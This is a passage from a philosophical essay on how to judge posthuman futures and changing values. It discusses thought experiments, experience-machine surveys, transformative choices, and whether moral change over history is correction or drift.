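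Roden may well be right about where the evidence would come from, since experience often teaches people what theory can't. But that evidence is little help to someone deciding whether to create posthumans, because it arrives only after the decision, when any harm may already be done. Engineers could first make a single posthuman and keep her safely in a laboratory, but they would learn little from her about a posthuman civilisation. If Holm is right, they might not know how to judge her life even after meeting her.

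Becoming posthuman would give people much better access to posthuman lives, but, as Blackford warned, it might also change the values they judged by. Roden's claim is also only about what *might* happen. The members of the backup society have almost human minds, so we could assess much of their lives by asking them.

### Can we trust our reactions to strange cases?

The arguments so far all rely on imaginary cases, which some philosophers think are bad evidence. Kathleen Wilkes argues in *Real People* (1988) that philosophers usually leave out the background that a case depends on. If we are to imagine that people split in two like amoebas, Wilkes wants to know how often they split, whether they can predict or prevent it, and whether they still marry. Without answers, we don't know what we are imagining, and each of us will fill in the gaps differently. Similarly, a reader who imagines that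 backups in the backup society fail every few years will judge a killing there more harshly than one who imagines that they never fail.

Jonathan Dancy, in *The Role of Imaginary Cases in Ethics* (1985), doubts that a verdict about an imaginary case can settle what to think about a real one. He holds that a feature can count in favour of an act in one situation and against it in another. Pleasure usually makes an act better, but a torturer's pleasure seems to make torture worse. If that is right, we can't isolate a feature in an imaginary case, decide how much it matters there and assume that it matters just as much in the backup society.

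In *How Outlandish Can Imaginary Cases Be?* (2011), Jakob Elster distinguishes two objections to outlandish cases. The first is that moral principles are supposed to guide us in this world, so cases from other worlds are irrelevant. The second is that our intuitions don't work properly on such cases. The first objection has little force here, since we are asking whether our principles apply to other worlds. The second is more serious, and resembles Schwitzgebel and Garza's doubt about moral intuition. We can misjudge a case even when its description is clear. For example, someone might read that a copy is happy to be deleted and can't help feeling that she must secretly be afraid.

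More detail would address some of Wilkes's worries, but not this last one. Varying the case to see which changes alter people's answers also helps, and researchers have now done this with a famous thought experiment.

### The reversal test

One likely source of error is *status quo bias*, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are. In *The Reversal Test* (2006), Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a way to detect it. If people think that increasing something would be bad, we ask whether decreasing it would be good. If they think that would be bad too, they must believe that the present amount is about right, and they should explain why.

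A woman might object to a treatment that would let people live to 160 in good health, because they would get bored and old ideas would take longer to die out. If asked whether she would like to shorten healthy life to 40, which should reduce boredom and replace old ideas faster, she would almost certainly say no. She would then have to explain why about 80 years is best, when that figure came from evolution and medicine and nobody chose it as the best length for a life.

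She may have a good explanation, just as we can explain why raising or lowering our body temperature by five degrees would be dangerous. She could also point out that the change itself would be disruptive, for example because pension funds would go bankrupt. The test shows that her complaints about boredom and old ideas were incomplete, not that she is wrong.

The reversal test is less useful for the strangest futures. Lifespan can go up or down, but merging a thousand people into one mind has no obvious reverse because it doesn't increase or decrease any one quantity. The test also relies on our present values to judge changes in both directions, so it can expose an inconsistency in those values without showing whether they apply to a posthuman.

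### The experience machine

In 1974 Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they wanted while they floated in a tank and believed it was all real. He expected most people to refuse to plug in, and philosophers have often used this refusal to argue against *hedonism*, the view that only pleasure and pain make a life go better or worse for the person living it. The case is less strange than a posthuman future, because someone in the tank still has a human mind and human experiences. If people's answers vary a lot even here, we should expect even more variation in stranger cases.

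Most people do refuse to enter the machine. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) gave Nozick's version to 79 first-year students, and 66 preferred reality. Felipe De Brigard had already reversed the question, asking undergraduates whether they would want to leave if they learned that their whole life so far had taken place in the machine. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, he told some of them nothing about their real lives, some that they were really in a maximum security prison, and some that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco. Only about half of the Monaco group wanted to leave. De Brigard concluded that people prefer the life they are used to, whether or not it is real.

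Each group had only 24 students, so the 13% who chose prison were three people. The reversed version also has its own bias, because the machine is now the status quo, as Rowland (2017) points out in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*. Basil Smith suggested another explanation, that people don't want to lose the relationships they have. According to the abstract of *Experience machine experiments*, Smith thinks this could be a rational preference. That seems right, since a woman who refuses to leave her husband for Monaco isn't irrationally attached to the status quo.

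Weijers tried to remove the bias by asking about a stranger, Boris, who has spent half his life in the machine and half in reality, and had nearly all his best experiences in the machine. A small majority thought that Boris should choose the machine. But Rowland noticed that the machine offered Boris much more pleasure, so someone could believe that reality matters and still think the extra pleasure matters more. Rowland repeated the survey online with a Boris who would be equally happy either way, and 73 of 81 participants chose reality for him.

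Rowland didn't let participants answer that the two lives were equally good. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* treats this as a mistake serious enough to undermine the study. Rowland can partly answer the objection, because participants explained their choices and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference. People who saw no difference should also have split about evenly between the two boxes. But the result shows at most that reality matters somewhat, because when everything else is equal, even a slight suspicion that reality is worth something is enough to decide the choice.

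Weijers (2018) tested Smith's suggestion directly in new surveys of people in the United States, reported in *Experience Machine Experiments*. One group considered going into a machine themselves. Another group got the same question but was also told that all their family and friends had already gone into machines of their own.

| Survey | Choice | Participants | Chose reality |
|---|---|---|---|
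| Weijers, students | Nozick's version | 79 | 84% |
| De Brigard | Leave the machine for an unknown life | 24 | 54% |
| De Brigard | Leave the machine for prison | 24 | 13% |
| De Brigard | Leave the machine for Monaco | 24 | 50% |
| Weijers, students | Boris, happier in the machine | 77 | 45% |
| Rowland, online | Boris, equally happy either way | 81 | 90% |
| Weijers, online | A machine for oneself | 140 | 58% |
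| Weijers, online | The same, with family and friends already in machines | 101 | 32% |

The groups differed in other ways too, so we shouldn't compare every row with every other. But the last two rows come from similar groups, and adding one paragraph changed the majority's answer. Most of the changes that made a difference, such as a prison sentence or the absence of one's family, are things people reasonably care about, so we shouldn't conclude that people answer at random. Many of the 84% who refused Nozick's machine may have been thinking about their children, so that figure isn't a good measure of how much people value reality.

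About a third of those who refused Nozick's machine in Weijers's study seemed to reject part of the set-up, for example by worrying that the machine would break down. Löhr (2019), in *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, reports evidence that philosophers' training doesn't protect them from such errors. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, among those who chose reality in Löhr's study, 46% of the philosophers and 39% of the others had either rejected part of the story or added something to it.

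De Brigard still thinks the original argument fails. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), he adds that people may refuse the machine because they dislike risk, and points to users of the virtual world Second Life who find meaning in simulated experiences. As virtual reality becomes more familiar, fewer people may find the machine frightening, and most may one day choose to plug in. It would then be unclear whether they had got over a prejudice or stopped caring about something that matters.

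## Whose values should guide a choice that changes values

If people grew used to virtual worlds and came to approve of the experience machine, their approval would be weak evidence that plugging in was a good idea, because living in those worlds would have helped shape their standards. The same problem arises with any *transformative choice*, a choice that changes the values the chooser will later use to judge it.

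The philosopher L. A. Paul discusses such choices in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Blackford reports that Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches people something they could learn only by having it and also changes the standards by which they evaluate it. Parenthood is a common example. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) says he has struggled for over a decade with whether to adopt a child. He would see less of his friends, which he would dislike now, but he has watched some of them become parents and start to value time with their children more than time with him. He doesn't know whether to judge the lost time with friends by his values today or by those he would have as a father.

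### "I'll be glad I did it"

Expecting to be glad of a choice afterwards is not enough reason to make it. Pettigrew gives a case based on work by Elizabeth Harman. Deborah wants a baby but has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at about forty. If she waits three months, there will be no such risk, but she will have a different child. She will love whichever child she has and be glad she didn't have another one instead. So if she conceives now, she will be glad she did, even though she clearly ought to wait.

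She will be equally glad whichever choice she makes, so her later gladness can't support one over the other. Her present preference for a child without the cancer decides between them. If she expected to be glad of one choice and miserable after the other, her later feelings would matter to the decision, because misery is bad whatever causes it.

Later approval can also have two sources, matching the two parts of Paul's definition. A new father may approve of adoption because he has learned what being a parent is like, or because he now cares about different things. Only the first would be a reason to think he was mistaken before, and nobody can tell from his approval alone which it is.

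### Parfit's Russian

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit describes a young nineteenth-century Russian socialist who distrusts what he may later approve of. He expects to inherit vast estates in several years and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a document that will give the land away automatically, which he can revoke only with his wife's consent. Then he makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. "I regard my ideals as essential to me," he says, and he tells her that if he loses them, she should think of him as somebody else. In middle age he loses his ideals and asks her to revoke the document.

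Normally, whoever receives a promise can release the person who made it. Parfit thinks the wife may refuse, because she made her promise to the young man and the older man can't release her on his behalf. Parfit thinks such cases depend on how strongly a person's earlier and later selves are connected by things like memory, character and ideals. If the connection is weak enough, we can treat the two selves almost as two people.

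In *Parfit and the Russians*, Beck (1989) points out that the same view should prevent the young man from binding the older one. If they are different enough that the older man can't release the wife from her promise, the younger man has promised away somebody else's inheritance. Beck adds that the wife will also have changed in twenty years, so she may no longer be bound by what her younger self promised. And if the husband she married has in effect died, she is his widow rather than the wife whose consent the document requires.

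In a reversed version of the example, a young landowner despises the peasants, fears he will grow softer with age, and makes his wife promise to stop him if he ever tries to give them anything. Few people would want her to keep that promise. This suggests we side with Parfit's young socialist mainly because we prefer his ideals, and not because he held them first.

### Choosing by present values

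Blackford argues most clearly for choosing by our present values when he criticises the writer Ted Chu, who wants humanity to create "cosmic beings" that would carry evolution forward without us. Blackford asks why anyone should adopt this goal unless it serves values they already have. We can ask the same about the values a person will have in twenty years. If she doesn't care about them at all now, it is hard to see how they could give her a reason to do anything.

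Someone who chooses by her present values may still want to change some of them. One of Pettigrew's characters, Giang, values seriousness in everything and sees no value in frivolity, but wishes he held these values a little less strongly. He could spend more time with his friend Gail, who has the balance right, and let her influence him. His present values include a view about which values to have, and that view supports the change.

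Such views don't settle every case, because they often change along with the values they are about. A childless woman may be glad that she doesn't want children, then become a parent and be just as glad that she does. She would approve of her own values in either life, so she can't use that approval to choose between them.

A more serious worry is that present values may be narrow or cruel. If a man brought up to despise his neighbours has no wish to become kinder, his present values give him no reason to try. Pettigrew wants a theory that makes it rational for people to escape their present values, and he admits that this conflicts with taking those values seriously.

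### Choosing by the values one will have

The obvious reason to use later values is that the later self has to live with the result. Pettigrew's brother, who loathed broccoli, joked that he didn't want to learn to like it, because then he would eat it. The joke works because he is judging a later dinner by his present taste. But a defender of present values can also explain why it works, since the brother already values enjoying his food and would later enjoy broccoli.

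Pettigrew's main example is harder to explain in this way. Aneri must choose between training for the police and working as a conservation officer for her local council. She would find police work frustrating now, because it leaves little room for self-direction. But people's values tend to adapt to their jobs, and if she joined the police she would probably come to value conformity. Police work would then suit her new values slightly better than conservation work would suit her current ones, so if only later values count, she must join the police.

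Pettigrew thinks this makes it too easy to give up one's values. If Aneri would drop self-direction as soon as she found a value that was easier to satisfy, we might doubt that she had ever valued it. The same rule could imply that someone living under an oppressive regime should learn to love it, which Pettigrew calls monstrous.

Using later values can also produce self-defeating advice. In *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006), Bykvist considers a woman who knows that if she marries, she will prefer being single, and that if she stays single, she will prefer being married. Under the rule "do whatever you will prefer having done", she should stay single once she decides to marry, and marry once she decides to stay single. The rule has the opposite fault in Deborah's case, where any decision she makes satisfies it.

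Bykvist's solution is to ignore how people would feel about lives they don't lead. What counts is how someone feels about a life while she is leading it. Here are some possible scores for the woman:

| | Her score for marriage | Her score for single life |
|---|---|---|
| If she marries | 4 | 7 |
| If she stays single | 9 | 6 |

She will score her own life at 4 if she marries and at 6 if she stays single, so she should stay single, even though she will then wish she had married. The 7 and the 9 don't matter, because they are her scores for lives she isn't leading.

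An example from Pettigrew makes this seem sensible, though it can sound paradoxical. A café offers two menus. With the first, you take a pill that makes you love lemon sorbet and love dark chocolate ice cream even more, and then you get the sorbet. With the second, you take a pill that makes you hate both, though you hate the chocolate slightly less, and then you get the chocolate. The first menu is plainly the better meal, even though you will wish you had been given chocolate instead.

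Bykvist raises a deeper problem in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*. He argues that we risk incoherence if we say that our preferences determine what is better for us and our desires determine what is good for us. For example, a woman might like her marriage but think she would prefer single life, and yet hate it if she led it. Single life would then be bad for her, but also better for her than her marriage, which is good for her.

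Bykvist's test makes the advice stable, but it doesn't remove the worry about oppression. A drug that made someone love a wretched life would raise her score for that life while she was living it.

### Weighing all of a person's selves

Pettigrew proposes giving every self some say. He compares a person to a university, whose members change over time, and the present self to its chief executive, who decides on behalf of them all. The present self should choose using her present beliefs about the world, but value each outcome by a weighted average of how her past, present and future selves would value it.

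Leave past selves aside and suppose that staying as she is would be worth 6 to a woman's present self and 6 to her later self. Changing is worth 2 to her present self but would be worth 10 to the later self it produced. If the present self has weight w and the later self has the rest, then

value of staying = 6w + 6(1 − w) = 6

value of changing = 2w + 10(1 − w) = 10 − 8w.

Changing is better only if 10 − 8w is greater than 6, which means the present self's weight, w, must be below one half. In Pettigrew's version of Aneri's choice, the later police officer scores her job at 18 instead of 10, so Aneri should join the police if her later self's weight is more than a quarter. These calculations assume that both selves' scores are on the same scale, which is more plausible for one woman at two ages than for a human and a posthuman.

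The result depends heavily on the weights, which Pettigrew bases on how closely the selves are connected. A self counts for more if it shares more memories and beliefs with the present self, or if its values are closer to the present self's. A past self can also be given more weight if it made sacrifices that benefit the present self.

Giving less weight to selves with distant values helps limit the influence of fanatical selves. If the weights were fixed, a later self could decide the choice by caring enough. A later self who scored the change at 102 would need a weight of only 4%, since 0.96 × 2 + 0.04 × 102 is already 6. Pettigrew considers Fernando, who wants to commit a tenth of his pension to charity but knows that by retirement he will want to leave the money to his children. The more strongly the older Fernando would object, the further his values are from the present Fernando's,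 so the less weight he gets. Pettigrew concludes that Fernando should commit the money. But this reasoning works only if the weight falls fast enough to cancel the rising score, and the idea of connection doesn't guarantee that it will.

It is also debatable how far Pettigrew's approach differs from choosing by present values, because the present self's values count directly and also help to determine how much every other self counts. The philosopher Sarah Moss suggested to Pettigrew that a person's present values might already include how much weight she wants to give her other selves' values. Pettigrew replies that these are separate attitudes, and that Aneri's liking for self-direction doesn't settle how much weight the values of a more conformist Aneri should get.

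Blackford could accept the arithmetic and treat the weights as one more thing that Aneri values now. The two views would disagree about a young man who doesn't care at all what happens to him at seventy. On Blackford's view, the young man's outlook may give him no reason to save, while Pettigrew's view is that he should still give his older self some weight because the two are connected.

### Learning to value something

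The three answers so far treat the earlier and later values as competing. In *Aspiration* (2018), Agnes Callard describes people who are already working towards values they don't yet fully have. A woman might start going to concerts because friends she admires hear something in string quartets that she can't. She knows that her present indifference may be a limitation, and she has a rough idea of what she is missing. If she loves quartets a year later, her approval reflects more than her new values, because she had set out to learn to hear what her friends heard.

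This seems to describe many changes much better than a contest between selves does. It also explains why someone can reasonably act for the sake of a value she can't yet explain or defend. But it works only if there is something to learn. A recruit to a cult may also think that he dimly sees what the older members see and that his doubts are a limitation, and he could describe his progress in exactly the same words as the concertgoer.

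Blackford borrows Callard's distinction between aspiration and adventure. Someone who trains as a doctor aspires to something fairly definite. A young American who goes to Europe to "find herself" is open to being changed but can't say how, so she is on an adventure. We learn less from her later approval than from the doctor's, because it can't show that she achieved an earlier aim.

### Being open to change

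Blackford draws on both aspiration and adventure to defend present values, which he thinks include some openness to their own change. People join the army, have children or fall in love, knowing that this will change what they care about. Children generally want to grow up, even if they sense that adults have other priorities. If we wanted to keep our present values exactly as they are, we would have to refuse all this, but Blackford doubts that many of us want that.

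He sees similar openness in liberal democracies. Many people there are glad that their ancestors couldn't foresee the future, because those ancestors might have prevented changes that now seem good, such as the weakening of many sexual taboos.

Blackford thinks this largely solves the problem in everyday cases. Someone considering parenthood has met parents and seen roughly which of their values changed, so she can ask whether she is willing to change in that way. Nobody has yet been through radical enhancement, so it has no role models, mentors or self-help books. Blackford calls it doubly unknown, because it would transform people and nobody has observed the transformation. He compares it to a high-risk adventure.

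Being willing to change in some ways doesn't commit a person to accepting every change, however well she understands what it would be like. A woman may be open to becoming a parent but not to becoming someone who doesn't care about her children.

Because of the uncertainty, Blackford favours small steps. He doesn't oppose removing many human limits within a few generations, but he thinks people should proceed through moderate enhancement, pausing to assess the changes and decide whether to continue. At each stage, they should try to limit how awful the worst outcome could be, judged by the values they hold at the time.

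### Do small steps solve the problem?

Changing in small steps greatly reduces people's ignorance about what they are choosing. Once some people have lived to 110 in good health, others can ask them what it is like before deciding whether to aim for 130. If the first group is miserable, everyone else can decide not to go further. Otherwise, each group provides role models for the next, so what began as an adventure can become something more like aspiration.

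But small steps don't settle whose values should count, and they can make that question harder to notice. Like the generations who gradually came to see killing as property damage, people who paused to review a long series of enhancements would judge them by values that the earlier steps had shaped. They could end up with a result they would have rejected at the start.

Weighing the selves doesn't prevent this. Suppose the woman for whom staying is worth 6 could make the whole change at once, which is worth 2 to her and 10 to her later self. That self's values are so distant from hers that she gives it a weight of only 0.2. Changing is then worth 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 3.6, so she refuses. But if she is offered a small first step, worth 5 to her and 8 to a later self who is very like her and gets a weight of 0.5, the step is worth 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 8 = 6.5, so she accepts. If her later selves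 accept similar offers, she will eventually make the whole change she refused.

If she can foresee the later steps, she should count them when deciding whether to take the first. A first step that will probably lead to nine more isn't a small choice, and she can judge the likely outcome by her present values before taking it. This helps less if nobody can foresee the outcome, which was Blackford's reason for recommending small steps.

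It might also help if people wrote down at the start which losses would count as a reason to stop, and if some of them declined each step, so that somebody always judged by the older values. Being able to reverse each step would help too. But somebody who no longer misses what she has lost is unlikely to go back for it, and later generations may regard the written list as a record of old prejudices, and they may sometimes be right.

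Blackford's advice is good mainly because it helps people avoid outcomes they would consider disastrous both before and after the change. It does much less to protect them from a change they would have hated beforehand but will welcome afterwards.

### When the later judges are other people

A society can also make a transformative choice. As Blackford notes, a nation might adopt a policy whose results its citizens would have rejected if they had foreseen them, but they might later welcome those results because the policy changed their standards.

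Governments already face a mild version of this problem. A *nudge* steers people towards one option without forbidding the others, as when an employer enrols staff in a pension unless they opt out. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge is legitimate if the people it affects judge that it made them better off. *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2022) discusses an objection by Paul and Sunstein that this test fails for transformative choices. If a government nudged couples into having children, the new parents might well approve, but perhaps only because parenthood had changed their values.

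Those parents at least are the same people before and after. When a choice takes a century to have its main effects, the people who bear the early burdens will be dead and others will get the benefits. Aneri can accept some frustration now for her own later satisfaction, but the contentment of strangers can't compensate the present members of a society. They also have much weaker connections to those strangers than Aneri has to her later self, since they will share no memories with them and perhaps few values.

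Beck's objection to the young Russian becomes stronger too. It is debatable whether a man of fifty is a different person from the man he was at thirty, but a country's citizens in two hundred years will certainly be different people from those alive today. If one self can't bind another by a promise, a generation can hardly bind its descendants by promising on their behalf.

The choice may also determine who exists. Deborah's decision determines which child she has, and a policy that changes when people meet and have children will eventually lead to an entirely different population. If one policy produces the Greens and another produces the Blues, each group may be glad of the policy that produced it, partly because its members wouldn't otherwise have been born. As in Deborah's case, this gladness gives no reason to choose one policy over the other if both groups would feel it.

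Pettigrew's weighted average is also harder to use here. He assumes that every possible outcome contains the same number of selves, a simplification he says a complete theory would have to remove. Consider a society of a million people who score staying as they are at 6 and changing at 2. Changing would add new people who score it at 10. If everyone counts equally and there are a million new people, changing scores (2 + 10) ÷ 2 = 6 on average, the same as staying. With 99 million new people, the average rises to (2 + 99 × 10) ÷ 100 = 9.92. Planners could therefore justify almost any policy by creating enough people who liked it, which would be easy if people could copy themselves.

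We might instead count only the people who will exist whatever we choose. That would stop planners from justifying a choice by creating people who will approve of it, but it would also allow them to create a billion miserable people, because those people would not count.

Bykvist's test handles misery better because it rates each possible society by how its people would feel about the lives they led there. A society whose people hated their lives would rate badly, whoever they were. But a society of contented servants would still rate very well, so officials who rejected it would have to rely on their own judgement that freedom matters.

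## Whether later values are corrections or mere changes

The contented servants could reply that the officials' values are outdated. Officials in 1800 who rejected a future in which women voted would also have trusted their own judgement, and most people now think they would have been wrong. Whether this reply should worry today's officials depends on why the servants came to value obedience. A change in values is a *correction* if it responds to better reasons or information. Otherwise it is *value drift*, as when a ruler promotes obedient people until nobody remembers wanting anything else.

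Anti-realists can use this distinction too. They deny that later people could discover moral facts, but they can still ask which values a person would keep if she knew more and thought more carefully.

### When disagreement is evidence against us

Suppose a woman thinks there is a 30% chance that it is wrong to delete copies who agreed to be deleted. She then somehow learns that people in 2300 condemn the practice. If later values are mostly corrections, people in 2300 might condemn 80% of the practices that are wrong and only 20% of those that aren't. The chance that deletion is wrong is then

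(0.3 × 0.8) ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.24 ÷ 0.38, or about 63%.

If values only drift, people in 2300 are no more likely to condemn a wrong practice than one that isn't wrong, so she should stay at 30%. If she thinks correction and drift are equally likely, and that people whose values had drifted would condemn half of all practices, she should move to about 44%.

Someone today can only predict what people in 2300 will think, and predicting a correction is odd. Gwern's online essay *The Narrowing Circle* compares it to guessing coin tosses. Someone who knows that the coin will land tails should already be guessing tails, and someone who knows that good reasons will persuade her to give up meat should already have given it up. But people don't always act on reasons they can see. Thomas Jefferson surely saw that slavery would end, yet he kept his slaves. A prediction about later values is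 therefore most useful to someone who suspects that her present view rests on habit or convenience, because she can use it to work out where to look for reasons she has been avoiding.

### Telling correction from drift

A change in values is most clearly a correction when it comes from better information. Gwern quotes C. S. Lewis, who said the English stopped executing witches because they stopped believing in them. Lewis saw no moral advance in this, since nobody would call a man humane for not setting mousetraps if he thought there were no mice. The principle about people who murder their neighbours by magic stayed the same, and only a judgement derived from it changed. A witch-hunter could have accepted the change if he had known the facts.

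Greater consistency is a weaker sign that a change in values is a correction. Anthis and Paez (2021), in *Moral circle expansion*, report that about 87% of American adults believe farmed animals can feel pain roughly as humans do, yet around 99% of those animals live on factory farms, and the share of people who call themselves vegetarian has stayed at 5–6% since 1999. Americans could remove this tension by treating animals better or by deciding that pain matters less than they thought, and consistency alone doesn't favour either change.

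Another useful question is whether people would have reached the same values if somebody else had held power. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from a research organisation that studies the long-term future, gives the example of the Mormon Church, which once endorsed polygamy. The US government pressed the Church hard to end the practice, and in 1890 the Church's president announced a revelation against it. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. If the government had pressed just as hard for polygamy, they might well approve of it, so their disapproval is weak evidence that polygamy is wrong.

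The end of slavery is harder to classify. Danaher thinks it is probably no accident that legal abolition came after the industrial revolution, because machines had reduced the need for slave labour. Anthis and Paez cite historical work finding that the slave trade was highly profitable in the years before Parliament outlawed the British trade in 1807, and they credit a movement that appealed mainly to moral concerns. If they are right, British opinion changed at least partly in response to reasons. But many other countries gave up slavery because Britain pressed them to, so the same change in values can be a correction in one place and submission in another. The countries that submitted were not wrong to abolish slavery, but counting them overstates how many people the arguments persuaded.

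People can still disagree about how these tests apply, because their values affect what they count as a better reason. A devout villager from 1400 wouldn't accept that her descendants corrected her views on sex when they lost their faith. Street's argument about natural selection raises a similar doubt about everyone's values, since even careful reflection starts from attitudes that evolution shaped.

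### The expanding circle

The best-known historical argument for correction concerns the *moral circle*, the set of beings whose interests people take into account. In 1869 the historian W. E. H. Lecky wrote that human benevolence at first extends only to the family, then to a class, a nation and all humanity, and finally to animals. The philosopher Peter Singer popularised the idea in *The Expanding Circle* (1981), arguing that reason helps drive the expansion.

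Anthis and Paez say that a community's circle has expanded if it now gives more consideration to some beings who used to get less than full consideration. This definition doesn't require the change to be an improvement, so people can agree that a circle has expanded and still think it was a mistake. It also counts only gains. Suppose a society stops caring about a group of 1,000 people and starts caring about two groups of 100. Its circle now includes one more group but 800 fewer individuals.

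Anthis and Paez also argue that one expansion of moral concern encourages another. William Wilberforce campaigned against the slave trade and helped found the society that became the RSPCA. Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill opposed slavery, supported equality for women and thought that animals mattered. Scientists widely dismissed Donald Griffin, who had discovered echolocation in bats, when he began to study animal awareness, but in 2012 a group of prominent neuroscientists declared that humans are not alone in having the brain structures that generate consciousness. Anthis and Paez conclude that humanity should try to extend moral concern to every sentient being, meaning any that can have good or bad experiences, because agents should consider everyone their choices might harm or benefit.

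A few far-sighted reformers are weak evidence of a general trend, since historians can pick them out knowing which causes won. The scientists are better evidence because they changed their minds about a factual question, for reasons that had little to do with any power animals had gained.

### The narrowing circle

Gwern argues that the moral circle has also shrunk, and that people overlook this because they no longer believe in what fell outside it, or no longer think it matters. Ancient Greeks took the wishes of gods into account in public business. When a messenger reported that the god Pan had met him and complained of neglect, his city took the complaint seriously and made amends. Greek and Roman families held land partly because their ancestors' tombs were on it, whereas later Europeans ground up Egyptian mummies to make paint. American prisoners are a more recent example. Comedians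 joke about sexual abuse in prison, though the US Justice Department estimated that 216,000 people suffered such abuse in detention in 2008.

The mousetrap reply works for Pan, who can't be wronged if he doesn't exist, but not for prisoners, who do exist. The dead are an intermediate case, because they did exist and had wishes, and people who agree on every fact about them can still disagree about whether ignoring a will wrongs its author. Gwern also warns against mistaking safety for kindness. The United States hasn't executed anybody for treason in decades, but no modern traitor could expose it to invasion as Benedict Arnold could. If the country faced such a threat again, it might resume executing traitors, which would suggest that its values had never changed.

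Ruiz (2026), in *Beyond the Expanding Circle*, accepts that narrowing the circle can be progress and thinks the image of a circle hides too much. Ruiz distinguishes the circle's width (how many beings count at all) from its depth (how much each one counts). Societies that denied women the vote rarely gave them as little moral standing as a rock, so progress for women mostly added depth. Other progress concerns acts rather than beings, as when people stopped condemning interracial relationships and began to condemn casual sexual harassment. Ruiz objects that stretching "expanding the circle" to cover all of this would make it just another name for moral progress. It would also be of little use for predicting which beings or acts people will reconsider next.

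### Why any history can look like progress

Even if values changed at random, the people holding the latest ones would think values had been improving. Suppose a coin toss each century moves a society's values one step left or right along a line. The average squared distance between a century's values and those of century 100 equals the number of centuries between them, so it falls from 100 at the start to 25 in century 75 and 1 in century 99. Historians in century 100 would find that people's values had moved steadily closer to their own. People at the start who could look ahead would see values moving steadily away from theirs, and the historians should expect the same to happen after them.

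So past values moving towards ours isn't evidence of correction. Forethought calls it trivial that values have trended towards modern ones, and suggests three explanations unrelated to accuracy. The spread of liberal values may have been a single wave that could have turned out differently, for example if Germany had won the Second World War. Liberal values may suit industrial and post-industrial economies, in which case they may not suit an economy where machines have made human labour worthless. Or globalisation may have rewarded countries for conforming.

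People may also overestimate how much history has moved toward their values. On the utilitarian view that it is good to create more happy people, the move to small families was arguably an enormous loss. If the US fertility rate had never dropped below four children per woman, there would now be over a billion Americans. Factory farming, which didn't exist in 1900, was killing more than 70 billion land animals a year by 2025.

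The book *Moral Teleology* nevertheless defends a moderate belief in progress, arguing that cultural evolution lets societies store good norms and build on them, and that the case for moral decline is weak. It denies that moral realism can explain this progress. Cultural evolution would make progress more than a coincidence, but it might favour norms that help a society function over norms that are good for everyone in it. Forethought points out that many oppressed groups won better treatment by striking, protesting and persuading, which chickens can't do. Digital servants wouldn't complain either if engineers had designed them to enjoy serving.

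### Future-proof ethics

The blogger Holden Karnofsky, in *Future-proof ethics*, looks for a way of making decisions now that will still look good after a great deal of moral progress. Common sense has approved of slavery and wife-beating, and he thinks anyone who relies on it today runs the same risk. He proposes to rely on three ideas instead:

- *Systemisation*: derive ethical conclusions from a few principles, and don't judge each case by intuition.
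- *Thin utilitarianism*: weigh all benefits and harms on one consistent scale, so that enough small benefits can outweigh any harm.
- *Sentientism*: count every being that can feel pleasure or suffer.

Our intuitions about particular cases may reflect what is convenient or fashionable. If we rely on only a few principles, we can examine each closely and choose ones that seem unlikely to depend on the conventions of our time. Like Schwitzgebel and Garza, he compares ethics to physics, where a good theory handles unfamiliar cases better than intuition does. His case for thin utilitarianism draws on the economist John Harsanyi, whose work he thinks comes close to showing that an ethics based entirely on other people's needs and wants must weigh benefits consistently. Saving a child from drowning would then be worth a fixed multiple of giving another child an education, and less than sparing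 enough people a speck of dust in the eye.

Karnofsky adds that utilitarians have a good record. Bentham, who died in 1832, wanted to end slavery and to stop punishing homosexual acts. But the judge James Fitzjames Stephen, also a utilitarian, attacked Mill's defence of liberty and women's equality. Bentham may be famous partly because his side won. Systemisation isn't distinctively utilitarian. Roman Catholic ethics derives many rules from a few doctrines, and a Catholic could also say that her system protects her from the fashions of her time.

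Another objection is that we have no reason to care how later people judge us, since their values will simply be different. Karnofsky, in *"Moral Progress" vs. the simple passage of time*, answers that he means improvement and not just change. He wants to know what he would think after learning and reflecting more, and doesn't promise to accept whatever he or his descendants come to believe. This is the right answer, but it means future people's approval no longer supports the three ideas, and we have to judge them now by the reasons for them. Karnofsky doesn't fully endorse the resulting system. He balances it against common sense and won't let it override his rules against deceiving people and breaking his word.

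### Two kinds of deference

Suppose millions of digital minds, each descended from a human mind but vastly larger, spend a thousand years trying to understand everything humans have ever wanted to understand. We could defer to them in two ways. *Concrete deference* assumes they will answer our questions, such as whether it is good to create extra happy people. *Sublime deference* assumes they will think in concepts we don't have and drop many of our questions, just as doctors no longer ask which exorcism technique works best.

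Concrete deference can guide us a little, because if we have some idea of which arguments will hold up, we can guess the answer and give it some weight. Sublime deference gives us a reason to be humble but nothing in particular to do. We probably need both. The digital minds might tell us whether a woman restored from a backup in the backup society is the woman who died, or they might find the question as confused as we find Aristotle's question about the souls of plants. In either case we would defer to them because they had been trying to understand, whereas we would have no reason to defer to people whose values had been changed by a thousand years of advertising.

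### Forecasting future values

Danaher proposes *axiological futurism*, a systematic study of how values might change. It maps a *possibility space* of every combination of what people could count as good, whose good could matter, how they could rank these things, and how they should respond to them, such as by maximising or protecting them. A society moves through the space when it adds or drops a value, widens or narrows its moral circle, or changes its priorities. Both arguments and material conditions can cause these moves.

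Danaher builds on the historian Ian Morris's theory that values follow from how a society gets its energy. Foragers have an uncertain food supply, so they share. Farmers need a lot of labour and pass land down through families, so farming societies justify hierarchy and prize female chastity. Societies that burn fossil fuels tend to favour political and gender equality and to tolerate little violence. Danaher replaces energy with intelligence, meaning the ability to solve problems, and draws a triangle whose corners represent societies that rely on the intelligence of individuals, groups or machines. Near the individual corner, people would admire self-reliance and reward clever individuals. Halfway between the individual and group corners, they would mix those values with ones that help groups work together. He calls the model informed speculation.

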